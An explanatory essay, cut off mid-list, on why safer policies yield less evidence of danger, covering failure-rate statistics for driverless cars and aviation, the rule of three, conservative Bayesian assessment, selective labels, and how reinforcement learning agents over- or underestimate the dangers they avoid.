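# How to measure a danger that a safe policy avoids

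## Why a safer policy yields less evidence of danger

Engineers, regulators and insurers usually estimate how dangerous a system is by running it, or watching others run it, and counting how often it does harm. This works well when the system does harm fairly often, but less well as the system improves, because a better system produces fewer harmful events to count, and one that avoids a hazard altogether produces none. This problem occurs in aviation, driverless cars, lending and bail decisions, and software agents that learn by trial and error.

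The safer a policy is, the less data it yields about the dangers it avoids. Waymo's public data page, *Safety Impact*, covers 271.3 million miles that the company's taxis drove without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Over that distance, the taxis had 94.82% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. Those figures imply about 58 crashes for the human drivers and about 3 for the taxis. A rate based on 58 crashes has a typical error of about 13% of its own size, while a rate based on 3 crashes has a typical error of about 58%. The same mileage therefore gives a much less precise rate, in proportion, for the safer driver.

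Aviation has had this problem for decades. In *The Safety Paradox*, Searle (2026), safety director of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, writes that accident reports were one of the biggest drivers of safety in the early days of flying. There was one accident for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for every 760,000 in 2025. Searle's paradox is that many states seem to have lost the capacity to investigate accidents now that they have so few. The same decline also creates the statistical paradox, because fewer accidents leave less evidence of the danger. At the 2005 rate, the 38.7 million flights of 2025 would have produced about 144 accidents, and IATA (2026) counted 51.

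Accident counts become very small when they are split by region. The accident rate of airlines in the Middle East and North Africa fell from 1.09 per million flights in 2024 to 0.53 in 2025, but this was a drop from two accidents to one. If the true rate had stayed constant at 1.5 accidents a year, the second year would by chance have had fewer accidents than the first nearly 40% of the time.

### Policies, failures and the people who count them

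A *policy* is a rule, learned or written, that selects an action in each situation. A bank's lending criteria are a policy, and so is the neural network that steers a car. A *failure* is the harmful event whose probability we want to know. The *unsafe region* is the set of situations and actions that are likely to lead to failure, which a safe policy avoids. The probability that one trial (a flight, a mile, an answered request) ends in failure is *p*. It depends on both the policy and the conditions, so the same car may have a different *p* in Phoenix than in Oslo.

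Anyone counting failures has to define them before starting and keep to that definition. IATA counts damage to an aircraft as an accident if it exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's hull reserve value, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted the dollar figure for inflation since 2005, so milder damage now qualifies, and the accident rate understates how much safer flying has become. With 51 accidents in a year, a small shift in what qualifies can matter as much as a real change in safety.

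Evaluators and learners, whether people or programs, both need failures. An evaluator uses them to judge a fixed policy, while a learner uses them to change the policy. Each successful change makes failures rarer.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, work out how this affects the training of a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters along a gradient, the direction that most improves its performance, which the program estimates by averaging over a batch of data. Suppose that only a share ρ of the data, the critical moments, carries information about safety, and that the contributions of ordinary driving average out to zero. Ordinary driving still adds noise. If its individual contributions are as large as those of the critical moments, the variance of the average is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the program counted only the critical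 moments. If ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large. The assumption of equal size is most plausible early in training, when a network with random starting values produces noise everywhere. Liu and Feng point out that the program can't keep only the crashes, because it also needs the near misses in which the car did the right thing.

A shortage of unsafe examples also affects learners that work from recorded data. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) tested this by keeping a random 10% of the unsafe examples in its training sets and repeating the draw three times. FISOR, an existing method, was more sensitive to which examples were kept. The paper's own method, PROCO, uses a model to generate additional unsafe examples and was largely insensitive. Average results changed little for either method, so the effect was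 modest in these tests.

### What precision costs

The arithmetic for the evaluator is short. Score each trial 1 if it ends in failure and 0 if it does not. The score has mean p and variance p(1−p). The average of n independent scores is the natural estimate of p, and its variance is p(1−p)/n. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root:

standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

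To express the error as a fraction of the quantity itself, divide by p:

relative error = √((1−p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) when p is small

In n trials with failure probability p, the expected number of failures is np. When p is small, the relative error of the estimated failure rate is about 1/√(np), so running more trials reduces the error only by raising the expected number of failures. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) gives the number of trials needed for a relative error δ as 1/(pδ²). A relative error of 10% therefore requires 100/p trials, which produce about 100 failures whatever the value of p.

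Halving the error in an estimated failure probability takes four times as many samples. *Rare-Event Simulation of Outage Probability in GSC/MRC Systems under Rician Fading* (2025), a paper on radio links that almost never drop out, requires an estimate within 5% of the truth with 95% confidence. That takes roughly 1,540 failures, or 1.54 × 10¹² samples when the failure probability is one in a billion.

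Beck and Zuev note that the accuracy of plain counting does not depend on the shape of the set of failures or on the number of variables that describe the system. An evaluator can therefore measure how often a system fails without knowing how it fails. But the trials must be independent and drawn from the conditions of actual use, so ten thousand runs down the same empty road count as far fewer than ten thousand trials.

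Take three policies and give each of them 10,000 trials.

| Failure probability | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Standard error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | practically zero | 0.0010 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.00032 | 32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.000032 | 316% |

For the safest of the three policies, every possible estimate is far from the true failure rate in relative terms. Nine times in ten, the evaluator sees no failures and estimates zero. Otherwise, the evaluator sees at least one failure and estimates at least 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the true rate. For this reason, *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) treats an estimate of zero as a substantial error, even though it differs from the true rate by only 0.00001.

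Whether that name is appropriate for it depends on the use. The standard error in the last row is about 30 times smaller than in the first, so by that measure the evaluator knows the safest policy best.

### When the shortage matters

Specialists in rare events mostly measure error relative to the true probability. *Safe Start* (2026), on decisions under extreme risk, calls an estimate good if its error is at most a fraction ε of that probability, and explicitly sets absolute error aside. Relative error is the right standard for only some purposes.

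There is no real paradox in a safer policy yielding less evidence of danger if we only want to estimate expected loss under unchanged conditions, because the uncertainty shrinks along with the danger. Suppose an insurer will cover the next 10,000 uses under the same conditions as the trials, and every failure costs $1 million. For the policy that fails once in 100 uses, the expected loss is $100 million and the error in the estimate is about $10 million. For the policy that fails once in 100,000, the expected loss is $100,000 and the error is about $320,000. The relative error is thirty times larger for the safer policy, but the insurer has less to worry about because the expected loss and the error are both much smaller in dollars.

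That error is less reassuring when the tolerable rate is very low. An error of 0.000032 is small compared with a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it is 32 times a limit of 1 in a million. Liu and Feng put human driving at about one fatality per 10⁸ miles, and mention commentators who want driverless cars to be between 2 and 100 times safer, which could mean fewer than one fatality per 10¹⁰ miles. Measuring such a rate to within 10% would take a trillion miles, about as much as all the vehicles in the United States drive in four months. Showing only that the rate is below a limit takes fewer miles, though the number still grows as the limit falls. Waymo says that it does not yet have enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, so it publishes no separate figure for them. Over the same miles, its figures imply about 183 crashes with any reported injury, enough to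 measure that rate with a relative error near 7%.

A test can also be too small to measure failures that matter at scale. A policy that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 trials without failure, and one that fails once in a million has a 99% chance, so a run without failures hardly helps to tell them apart. Over a billion uses, though, the first policy would fail about 10,000 times and the second about 1,000.

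An estimate of a policy's failure rate can become badly wrong when conditions change. Suppose a policy fails only on ice, where it fails one time in ten, and ice turns up in one trial out of 10,000. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. In 10,000 trials it meets ice about once and most likely gets through. If the policy moves to a place where one trial in ten is icy, its failure rate becomes 1 in 100. The error in the original estimate was small only because ice was rare. Ice is now a thousand times more common, and the evaluator knows almost nothing about how the policy handles it.

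Some learners also need an estimate of danger to stay safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), a simulated agent finds its way around a map with the help of a critic, a learned estimate of the probability that a course of action will lead to a safety violation. On the larger map, the critic correctly assigned high probabilities to courses that led into a military zone or past a school during school hours. With a critic trained in advance, the agent committed almost no violations. With a critic that was still learning while the agent acted, it committed some, though 87% and 83% fewer than the two baselines that also solved the task consistently. Such an agent depends on its critic being accurate about places it has stopped visiting, and the critic's estimates can get worse as the agent behaves more safely.

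### The policy's failure rate and the region's danger

The ice example contains two unknowns that are easy to run together. One is how often this policy fails. The other is how dangerous the region is that the policy avoids. Write q for the probability that a trial enters the unsafe region and r for the probability that an entry ends in failure. If failures happen nowhere else, then

p = q × r

The policy enters the region with probability q per trial and fails with probability r once inside, so its failure rate is p = qr. In n trials the evaluator sees about nq entries, and only those entries give any information about r. A more cautious policy has a smaller q, which leaves r less certain. At q = 0 the policy never fails, and its records are identical whether r is 1 in 1,000 or 9 in 10. More trials then improve the estimate of p but not of r.

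Banks and courts face this situation, which is known as the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank that learns whether a borrower will default only if it makes the loan. The problem is starker in bail decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that detaining a defendant before trial prevents the outcome that a risk score is supposed to predict, which is failure to appear in court. A court can therefore know precisely how often the people it releases fail to appear without knowing how many of those it detains would have appeared.

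Theorems limit how accurately any experiment can measure how bad an option is while rarely using it. *Beyond ATE* (Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi, 2025) studies trials that assign people to one of two treatments and adjust the assignment as results come in. It proves that no design can minimise both the harm done during the trial and the error in the estimated difference between the treatments. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) proves a related limit for trials in which participants affect one another. Its argument compares two possible worlds that differ only slightly in how good the rarely used option is. An experimenter who seldom tries that option collects nearly the same data in both worlds, so their estimate of its value must be wrong in at least one of them.

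Someone who only has to pick the better of two treatments may never need to know how bad the other one was, because choosing between two options takes less information than measuring the gap between them. Li and colleagues prove that their designs all end in a policy with the lowest achievable loss after the trial, however the experimenter balances harm against precision.

The missing evidence becomes a problem when someone asks whether a cautious policy could be relaxed. Caution has drawbacks, such as refused loans, people held before trial and taxi rides that a company does not offer, and nobody can weigh these against a danger of unknown size. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where the company has driven few miles so far, and its cities have no appreciable snowfall. Another 271 million miles on the same streets would give a more precise estimate of how often its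 cars crash there, but would do little to help a regulator decide whether they should drive through a Minneapolis winter.

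## What a record without failures proves

An evaluator who sees no failures in 10,000 trials will estimate a failure rate of zero. That estimate may be wrong, but the record is still evidence that the rate is low, because a policy that failed on average once in 100 trials would almost never produce it. The evaluator can use the number of trials alone to work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

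### The rule of three

Suppose a policy completes n independent trials without failure, and each trial has the same failure probability p. The chance of such a run is (1−p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1−p) is almost exactly −p, so

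p ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero. They state the rule for groups of more than 30 patients. At exactly 30 patients, the rule gives an upper bound of 10% and the full equation gives 9.5%, so a surgeon whose first 30 operations had no complications may still have a complication rate of nearly one in ten.

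| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed, 95% confidence | Clean trials needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Lowering the bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many trials without a failure. The bound depends only on the number of these trials, n, so after 10,000 of them it is 3 in 10,000, whether the policy fails once in 100,000 trials or never.

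The 95% means that if the failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record of this length would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It is not the probability that the rate lies below 3/n. Calculating that probability also requires a belief about the rate from before the test.

One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Adding the bounds for separate components compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If two components have each completed n clean trials, adding their bounds gives 6/n for the chance that one or the other fails. But if the two rates added up to 6/n, both records would be clean only 0.25% of the time. The proper 95% bound on the sum is still 3/n.

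### How many miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance.

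Measuring the rate takes much longer than bounding it. The relative error depends on the number of failures, so an evaluator has to see about 96 deaths to estimate the rate within 20%. At the death rate of human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles of driving.

| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
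|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering the 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of it would have a 74% chance. So a clean record is a practical way to prove that a policy meets a standard only if the policy is far better than the standard.

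Kalra and Paddock add that the fatality rate for human driving has been falling. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and better-designed vehicles account for much of the fall since then. A fleet that takes a decade to finish its test may be held to a lower rate by the end.

### The driverless record by late 2026

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 fall just short of the 275 million. The company added about 17 million miles a month in the first half of the year, so it probably passed 275 million in July. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and without a count of failures, those miles can't be used to put a bound on the failure rate.

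The evidence is now strong for injuries. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Earlier peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found similar reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their results. The rate of injury crashes was 80% lower over 7.1 million miles, and a later breakdown by crash type over 56.7 million miles showed the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

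The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, provides an outside check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The check is independent on crashes but not on mileage, which the researchers had to take from Waymo because only Waymo publishes it.

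Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in their 50 million miles, but human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have had a 58% chance of doing equally well. The longer record includes deaths. Understanding AI reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo from behind as it turned into a parking lot and landing in front of another car. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and sent him into a driverless Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

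Whether those deaths count as failures depends on a definition that the evaluator should have fixed beforehand. If a failure is any fatal crash that involves the car, whoever caused it, two failures raise the distance required by Kalra and Paddock's test from 275 million miles to about 578 million. Their human figure would also have to change, because it is a rate of deaths per mile, whereas a fleet's record counts its vehicles' involvement in crashes. Waymo points out that the average police-reported crash in the United States involves 1.8 vehicles. The data so far don't suggest that Waymo's cars cause more deaths. The large fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but the data don't yet establish that.

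### Adding what the evaluator already believes

That last judgement uses evidence other than the count of deaths. Bayesian inference represents such evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over possible values of p. The evaluator multiplies the prior at each value of p by the chance of the observed record at that value, then rescales the result to add up to one, which gives the posterior. After n trials without a failure, the multiplier is (1−p)ⁿ, which shrinks the probability of high failure rates and barely changes that of low ones.

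The choice of prior barely affects the posterior when many failures are on record, but it matters a great deal when there are none. If the evaluator treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the 95% upper limit is again about 3/n. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, puts more weight near zero and gives about 1.9/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes from such conflicts that evaluators should put their real knowledge into the prior. It adds that a deliberately cautious bound can lead to worse decisions later. A hospital that compares a new device's bound of 3% (no failures in 100 uses) with an old device's known rate of 2% will keep the old one, even if everything else it knows about the new one is favourable.

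Few people can defend a complete prior distribution for a failure rate as low as one in a hundred million. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that choosing a prior for convenience adds assumptions nobody has justified, and that when no failures have been observed, those assumptions can determine the conclusion. They instead use conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini and others have also developed. The assessor states only the beliefs they can support, and the method finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable conclusion.

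In their driving example the assessor makes two statements. With confidence θ, the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. And it is certainly no lower than some floor, since tyres and engines fail even under perfect software. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all its weight on just two values. For a clean record and a required bound b above ε, those values are ε itself and a rate just above b. The posterior confidence that the rate is at most b is then at least

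θ(1−ε)ⁿ / [θ(1−ε)ⁿ + (1−θ)(1−b)ⁿ]

Take b as the human death rate and ε as a hundredth of it. The number of death-free miles needed for 95% posterior confidence depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts at even odds needs almost exactly the 275 million miles of the classical test, while one who starts at 90% needs a quarter as many. For this reason, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could reduce road testing to a feasible amount.

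The choice of floor hardly matters while the record is clean, but it can dominate the result after a single death. Suppose the assessor at 90% had set the floor at one failure in 10¹⁵ miles. After one death, the worst prior puts its favourable weight at that floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence for the unfavourable value. The distance needed rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. If the assessor had been able to defend a floor of one in 10¹⁰, it would have risen only to about 500 million.

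### Ultra-high reliability

Some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible test could confirm their reliability. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, both published in 1993, argued this for software. Their standard example is a flight-control system that may fail at most once in 10⁹ hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement takes 3 billion hours of operation without failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. If airline flights last two hours on average, the 38.7 million flights of 2025 add up to 77 million hours. At that rate, all the world's airlines together would need almost 40 years to reach 3 billion hours.

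Littlewood and Strigini also show that if every value of p is equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next m trials will be clean after n clean ones is (n+1)/(n+m+1). When m equals n, this is about one half, so a system that has run for a year without failure has, on this evidence alone, about an even chance of running for another year without one. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the worst-case version of this forecast for assessors who can state only part of a prior.

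Butler and Finelli argue that redundancy does not avoid the problem, because separate teams may make the same mistakes, so nobody can assume that their programs fail independently. If failures were independent, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli add that an experiment to rule out joint failures at such rates would need as much testing as the original claim.

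The usual reply is that testing is never the only evidence. Engineers know how they designed a system, and they can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Zhao and colleagues suggest building driverless cars with a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers could verify by conventional means without relying on machine learning. The assessor would base confidence in the subsystem on what fraction of earlier systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults.

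Suppose design evidence gives 90% confidence that a flight-control system fails at most once in 10¹¹ hours. By their formula, reaching 95% confidence in the target of once in 10⁹ hours would still take about 750 million hours without failure, or 86,000 years on one machine. Testing adds little at this level, so the prior has to supply nearly all the confidence. The design evidence must also support a failure rate lower than the target. If it supports only once in 10⁸ hours, the guaranteed confidence in the target is zero however long the system runs without failure, because the worst prior can put all the probability of rates below once in 10⁸ hours on rates that still miss the target. So Littlewood, Strigini, Butler and Finelli were right about testing, and the reply works only where the history of similar proofs is long and good enough to support the claim without testing.

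### What breaks the bound

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 scenarios 100 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the policy fails. Then the 10,000 clean trials count as only 100 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, not 0.03%. Partial dependence has a milder effect. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use a model in which the chance of a failure immediately after another failure, λ, can differ from the overall failure rate, p. If failures cluster, so that λ is well above p, the bound after n clean trials is roughly 3/(n(1−λ)). With λ at 0.9, this is ten times the usual bound. The evaluator has to estimate λ from other evidence, because a clean record contains no failures from which to measure how often one follows another.

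Test conditions may also differ from conditions in use, as they did for the policy that fails only on ice, and the evaluator then has to widen the bound. Suppose 10,000 trials produce no failures, but only 1% of them, or 100 trials, take place in rain. The failure rate in rain could then be as high as 3%. In a place where it rains half the time, the overall rate could reach 1.5%, which is 50 times the bound from the original test. The factor of 50 is the share of rain in use divided by its share in the test. For driverless cars, the largest gap of this kind has been freeways. They account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes but were absent from the IIHS study (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

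The same article also notes that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. This probably explains only a small part of the reduction in injuries, because Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, and their own airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

A policy can also leave its tested conditions by mistake. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right lane. Understanding AI reports that a car trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Even a long record on city streets would have provided little evidence of how the Waymo would behave when it had to stop on a freeway.

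If observers notice only half of the failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 6/n. Missing detail can also mislead assessors. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a car's planned manoeuvre. It can fail by interrupting needlessly or by letting a dangerous manoeuvre through. They show that when a log counts failures without recording which kind occurred, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can end up dangerously optimistic.

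Strictly, a clean record is evidence only about the software version that produced it. If a fleet drives 17 million miles a month and changes its software monthly, each version can show at best that its death rate is below about 18 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few for firm comparisons. Pooling is a fair way to measure what its cars have done so far, but using the pooled record to judge the newest release assumes that it is no worse than earlier ones.

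Assessors can state this assumption explicitly and assign it a probability. If an assessor is 95% confident that the old version meets a limit and 90% confident that the new one is at least as safe, they can be at least 85% confident that the new one meets the limit, however the two beliefs are related. Zhao and colleagues develop a fuller version with joint priors on the failure rates before and after a change. Salako and Muhammad describe how Bishop and colleagues tie conservative predictions to a staged release, in which a small fleet runs first and its safe operation justifies a larger one.

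Restarting the count after a failure is legitimate only if the policy has really changed. For example, a developer might run 10,000 trials of a policy that fails on average once in 1,000, announcing a fix after every failure but changing nothing that matters. If the developer then reports the longest streak without a failure as though it were a planned test, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate will be below the true rate about 37% of the time, instead of 5%.

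### Reporting a clean record

1. Before counting, write down what qualifies as a failure, which version of the policy is on trial and when the count starts and stops.
2. Give the number of trials along with the number of failures, and say how a failure would have come to light.
3. State the bound, 3/n for 95% confidence, next to the failure rate that would be acceptable.
4. Split the trials by the conditions most likely to matter, and give each group its own bound.
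5. Reduce n if trials repeat one another, and name any software versions whose records have been pooled.
6. If the claim goes beyond the bound, state the prior belief that supports it, the evidence for that belief and the least favourable result consistent with it.

The IIHS study covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in four cities from 2021 to 2024, under a succession of software releases and never on freeways. Federal crash reports list no fatal crash in those miles, and Teoh and colleagues assume that the press would have noticed an unreported one. If each mile carried the same, independent risk of a fatal crash, the rate was below 6 per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. Human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is well under that limit, so the record cannot show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers are deadlier.

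## How a learning agent loses track of the dangers it avoids

A learning agent changes its policy as it gets evidence, so its beliefs about a danger affect how much more it learns about that danger.

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number its designers choose to reflect how well it is doing. From this experience it estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run, and mostly takes the actions with the highest estimates. Once it estimates that an action leads to a crash, it stops taking that action and collects almost no more data about it. It may then keep overestimating the danger, or forget the danger and run into it again.

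### Fears that experience never corrects

Experience corrects estimates of danger that are too low but leaves many that are too high. Suppose an option fails 10% of the time, and learners give it up for good if it fails on the first try. One learner in ten will quit after that try and keep estimating the failure rate at 100%. A learner who wrongly believes the option never fails will keep using it and eventually see it fail.

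Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either. They offered it as an explanation of why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and change, a tendency usually attributed to a dislike of uncertainty. Learners who merely repeat what has worked will also drift away from risky options, because a risky option is more likely to start badly.

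Many learners overestimate the danger even if they are slower to quit. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% and a learner quits only when the rate it has seen is above 20%. About 34% of learners still quit within their first four tries, and their average estimate is 55%. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who cut back on an option without abandoning it. For example, suppose each learner makes one more try after a first failure and nine more after a first success. Nobody quits, but the average estimate is 13.6%, which is still above the true rate.

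An evaluator who has all the learners' records can avoid this bias by pooling the trials. In the last example, the learners make 9.2 tries each on average and 0.92 of them fail, which gives the correct rate of 10%. Averaging the learners' separate estimates is biased because it gives a learner that stopped after two tries as much weight as one that made ten. A single learner has only its own records, so it can correct an overestimate of the danger only by trying the option again, at the risk of another failure.

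### How a neural network forgets a danger

A learner that stores a separate estimate for each state and action in a table keeps its estimate of a danger after it stops visiting the dangerous states. Most realistic problems have too many states for a table, so agents use a neural network, in which all states share the same parameters. Training on safe states changes those parameters, which can alter the network's estimates for dangerous states that no longer appear in the data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

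*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018, first released in 2016) describes what happens when an agent that avoids failures forgets them. The paper studies deep Q-networks (DQNs), then a standard design for agents that play video games. A DQN typically keeps its recent experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. As the agent improves, it adds fewer failures to the buffer, and newer experience replaces the old ones. Training then no longer teaches the network that the states just before a failure are bad. The policy can drift back towards those states until the agent fails again, which puts new failures into the buffer.

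A heavier penalty for failure does not solve this, because the buffer eventually discards the penalty along with the failure. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, since failures become an ever smaller share of the training data.

Lipton and colleagues built a toy problem called Adventure Seeker to show the effect. A player starts on a hill of length 1 that slopes up to the right. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward is the player's height, but going over the edge ends the episode. The solution is to move left above some threshold and right below it. A DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with more training it began always moving right, probably because nearly all its recent data came from safe parts of the hill, where higher is always better.

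Their remedy was a second network, the *fear model* F, which predicts whether a state will lead to failure within k steps. Whenever the agent fails, the program copies the last k states into a permanent store of danger states, and the earlier states of that episode into a store of safe ones. Each training batch for the fear model draws half its examples from each store, with the label 1 for danger and 0 for safety. The program then subtracts the predicted danger from the value towards which it trains the agent's own network:

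target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated future reward of the best action there. The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. If the next state ends the episode in failure, the target is r − λ.

With k = 5 and λ = 40, all the agents with a fear model stopped dying on Adventure Seeker within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the plain DQN settled into a constant rate of failures, and the fear model greatly improved on it. With a small k, however, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing, because their fear models detected danger only five moves before a fall, too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues therefore set k to 20.

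On Atari games, where each lost life counted as a failure, the results were mixed. In Asteroids, the fear model led to fewer deaths and higher scores. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the plain DQN never scored in the time allowed, but the agent with the fear model learned to cross. In Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but left the death rate about the same.

Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying failures more often without a fear model, but this did not improve on the plain DQN. This suggests that the fear model's gains came from its early warning. They also proved that, for rewards between 0 and 1, an accurate fear model reduces the average reward by at most λε if the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.1%, the reduction is at most 4% of the maximum reward.

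The fear model is useful as an alarm, but its output is a poor measure of danger because half its training examples are danger states. A state that is equally common in the danger and safe stores gets a score of 0.5. But if only 1 in 1,000 recorded states came shortly before a failure, the true chance of failure from that state is 1 in 1,000. An evaluator who knows the real share of danger states can correct the scores, but that share changes with the policy and gets harder to estimate as the agent gets safer.

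### The safety paradox theorems

*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) calls a feedback loop in this kind of learning the *safety paradox*. As a policy becomes safer, the data contain fewer violations of its safety constraint, such as touching an obstacle or exceeding a speed limit. So the agent's estimate of danger gets worse, and the agent uses that estimate to decide how to stay safe.

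Their measure of danger is the *constraint decay function*. Start in state x, follow the policy, and let N be the number of steps until the first violation. Then

F(x) = E[γᴺ]

where E is the average over all the ways that events could unfold and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If x is itself a violation, F is 1. With γ = 0.99, a certain violation in 100 steps gives 0.37. If the policy can never reach a violation from x, then F is 0 and the state is *feasible*. The agent pursues reward where it estimates that it is safe to do so, and elsewhere tries to reduce F.

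Agents usually learn F one step at a time, from the rule that F is 1 in a violating state and otherwise γ times the average F of the next state. The theorems treat a simpler estimator, which runs K independent trajectories from x, calculates γᴺ for each and takes the average. Write μ for the mean of N and σ² for its variance. Assuming that both are finite in every state that is not feasible, Theorem 1 states that

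expected relative error ≤ |ln γ|σ/√K + (ln γ)²σ²/γ^μ

A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so μ rises, γ^μ shrinks and the second term grows. Both terms also grow with σ, and Theorem 2 gives conditions under which σ rises as well. Yang and colleagues call one policy safer than another in a state if its next step is less likely to bring it closer to a violation. They make three assumptions:

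- There is a continuous measure of distance to a violation, which is zero only in violating states.
- One step can change this distance by at most a fixed amount, so the agent must cross a series of bands one after another.
- Far from a violation, the time taken to cross the first band is only weakly correlated with the time taken to cross the rest.

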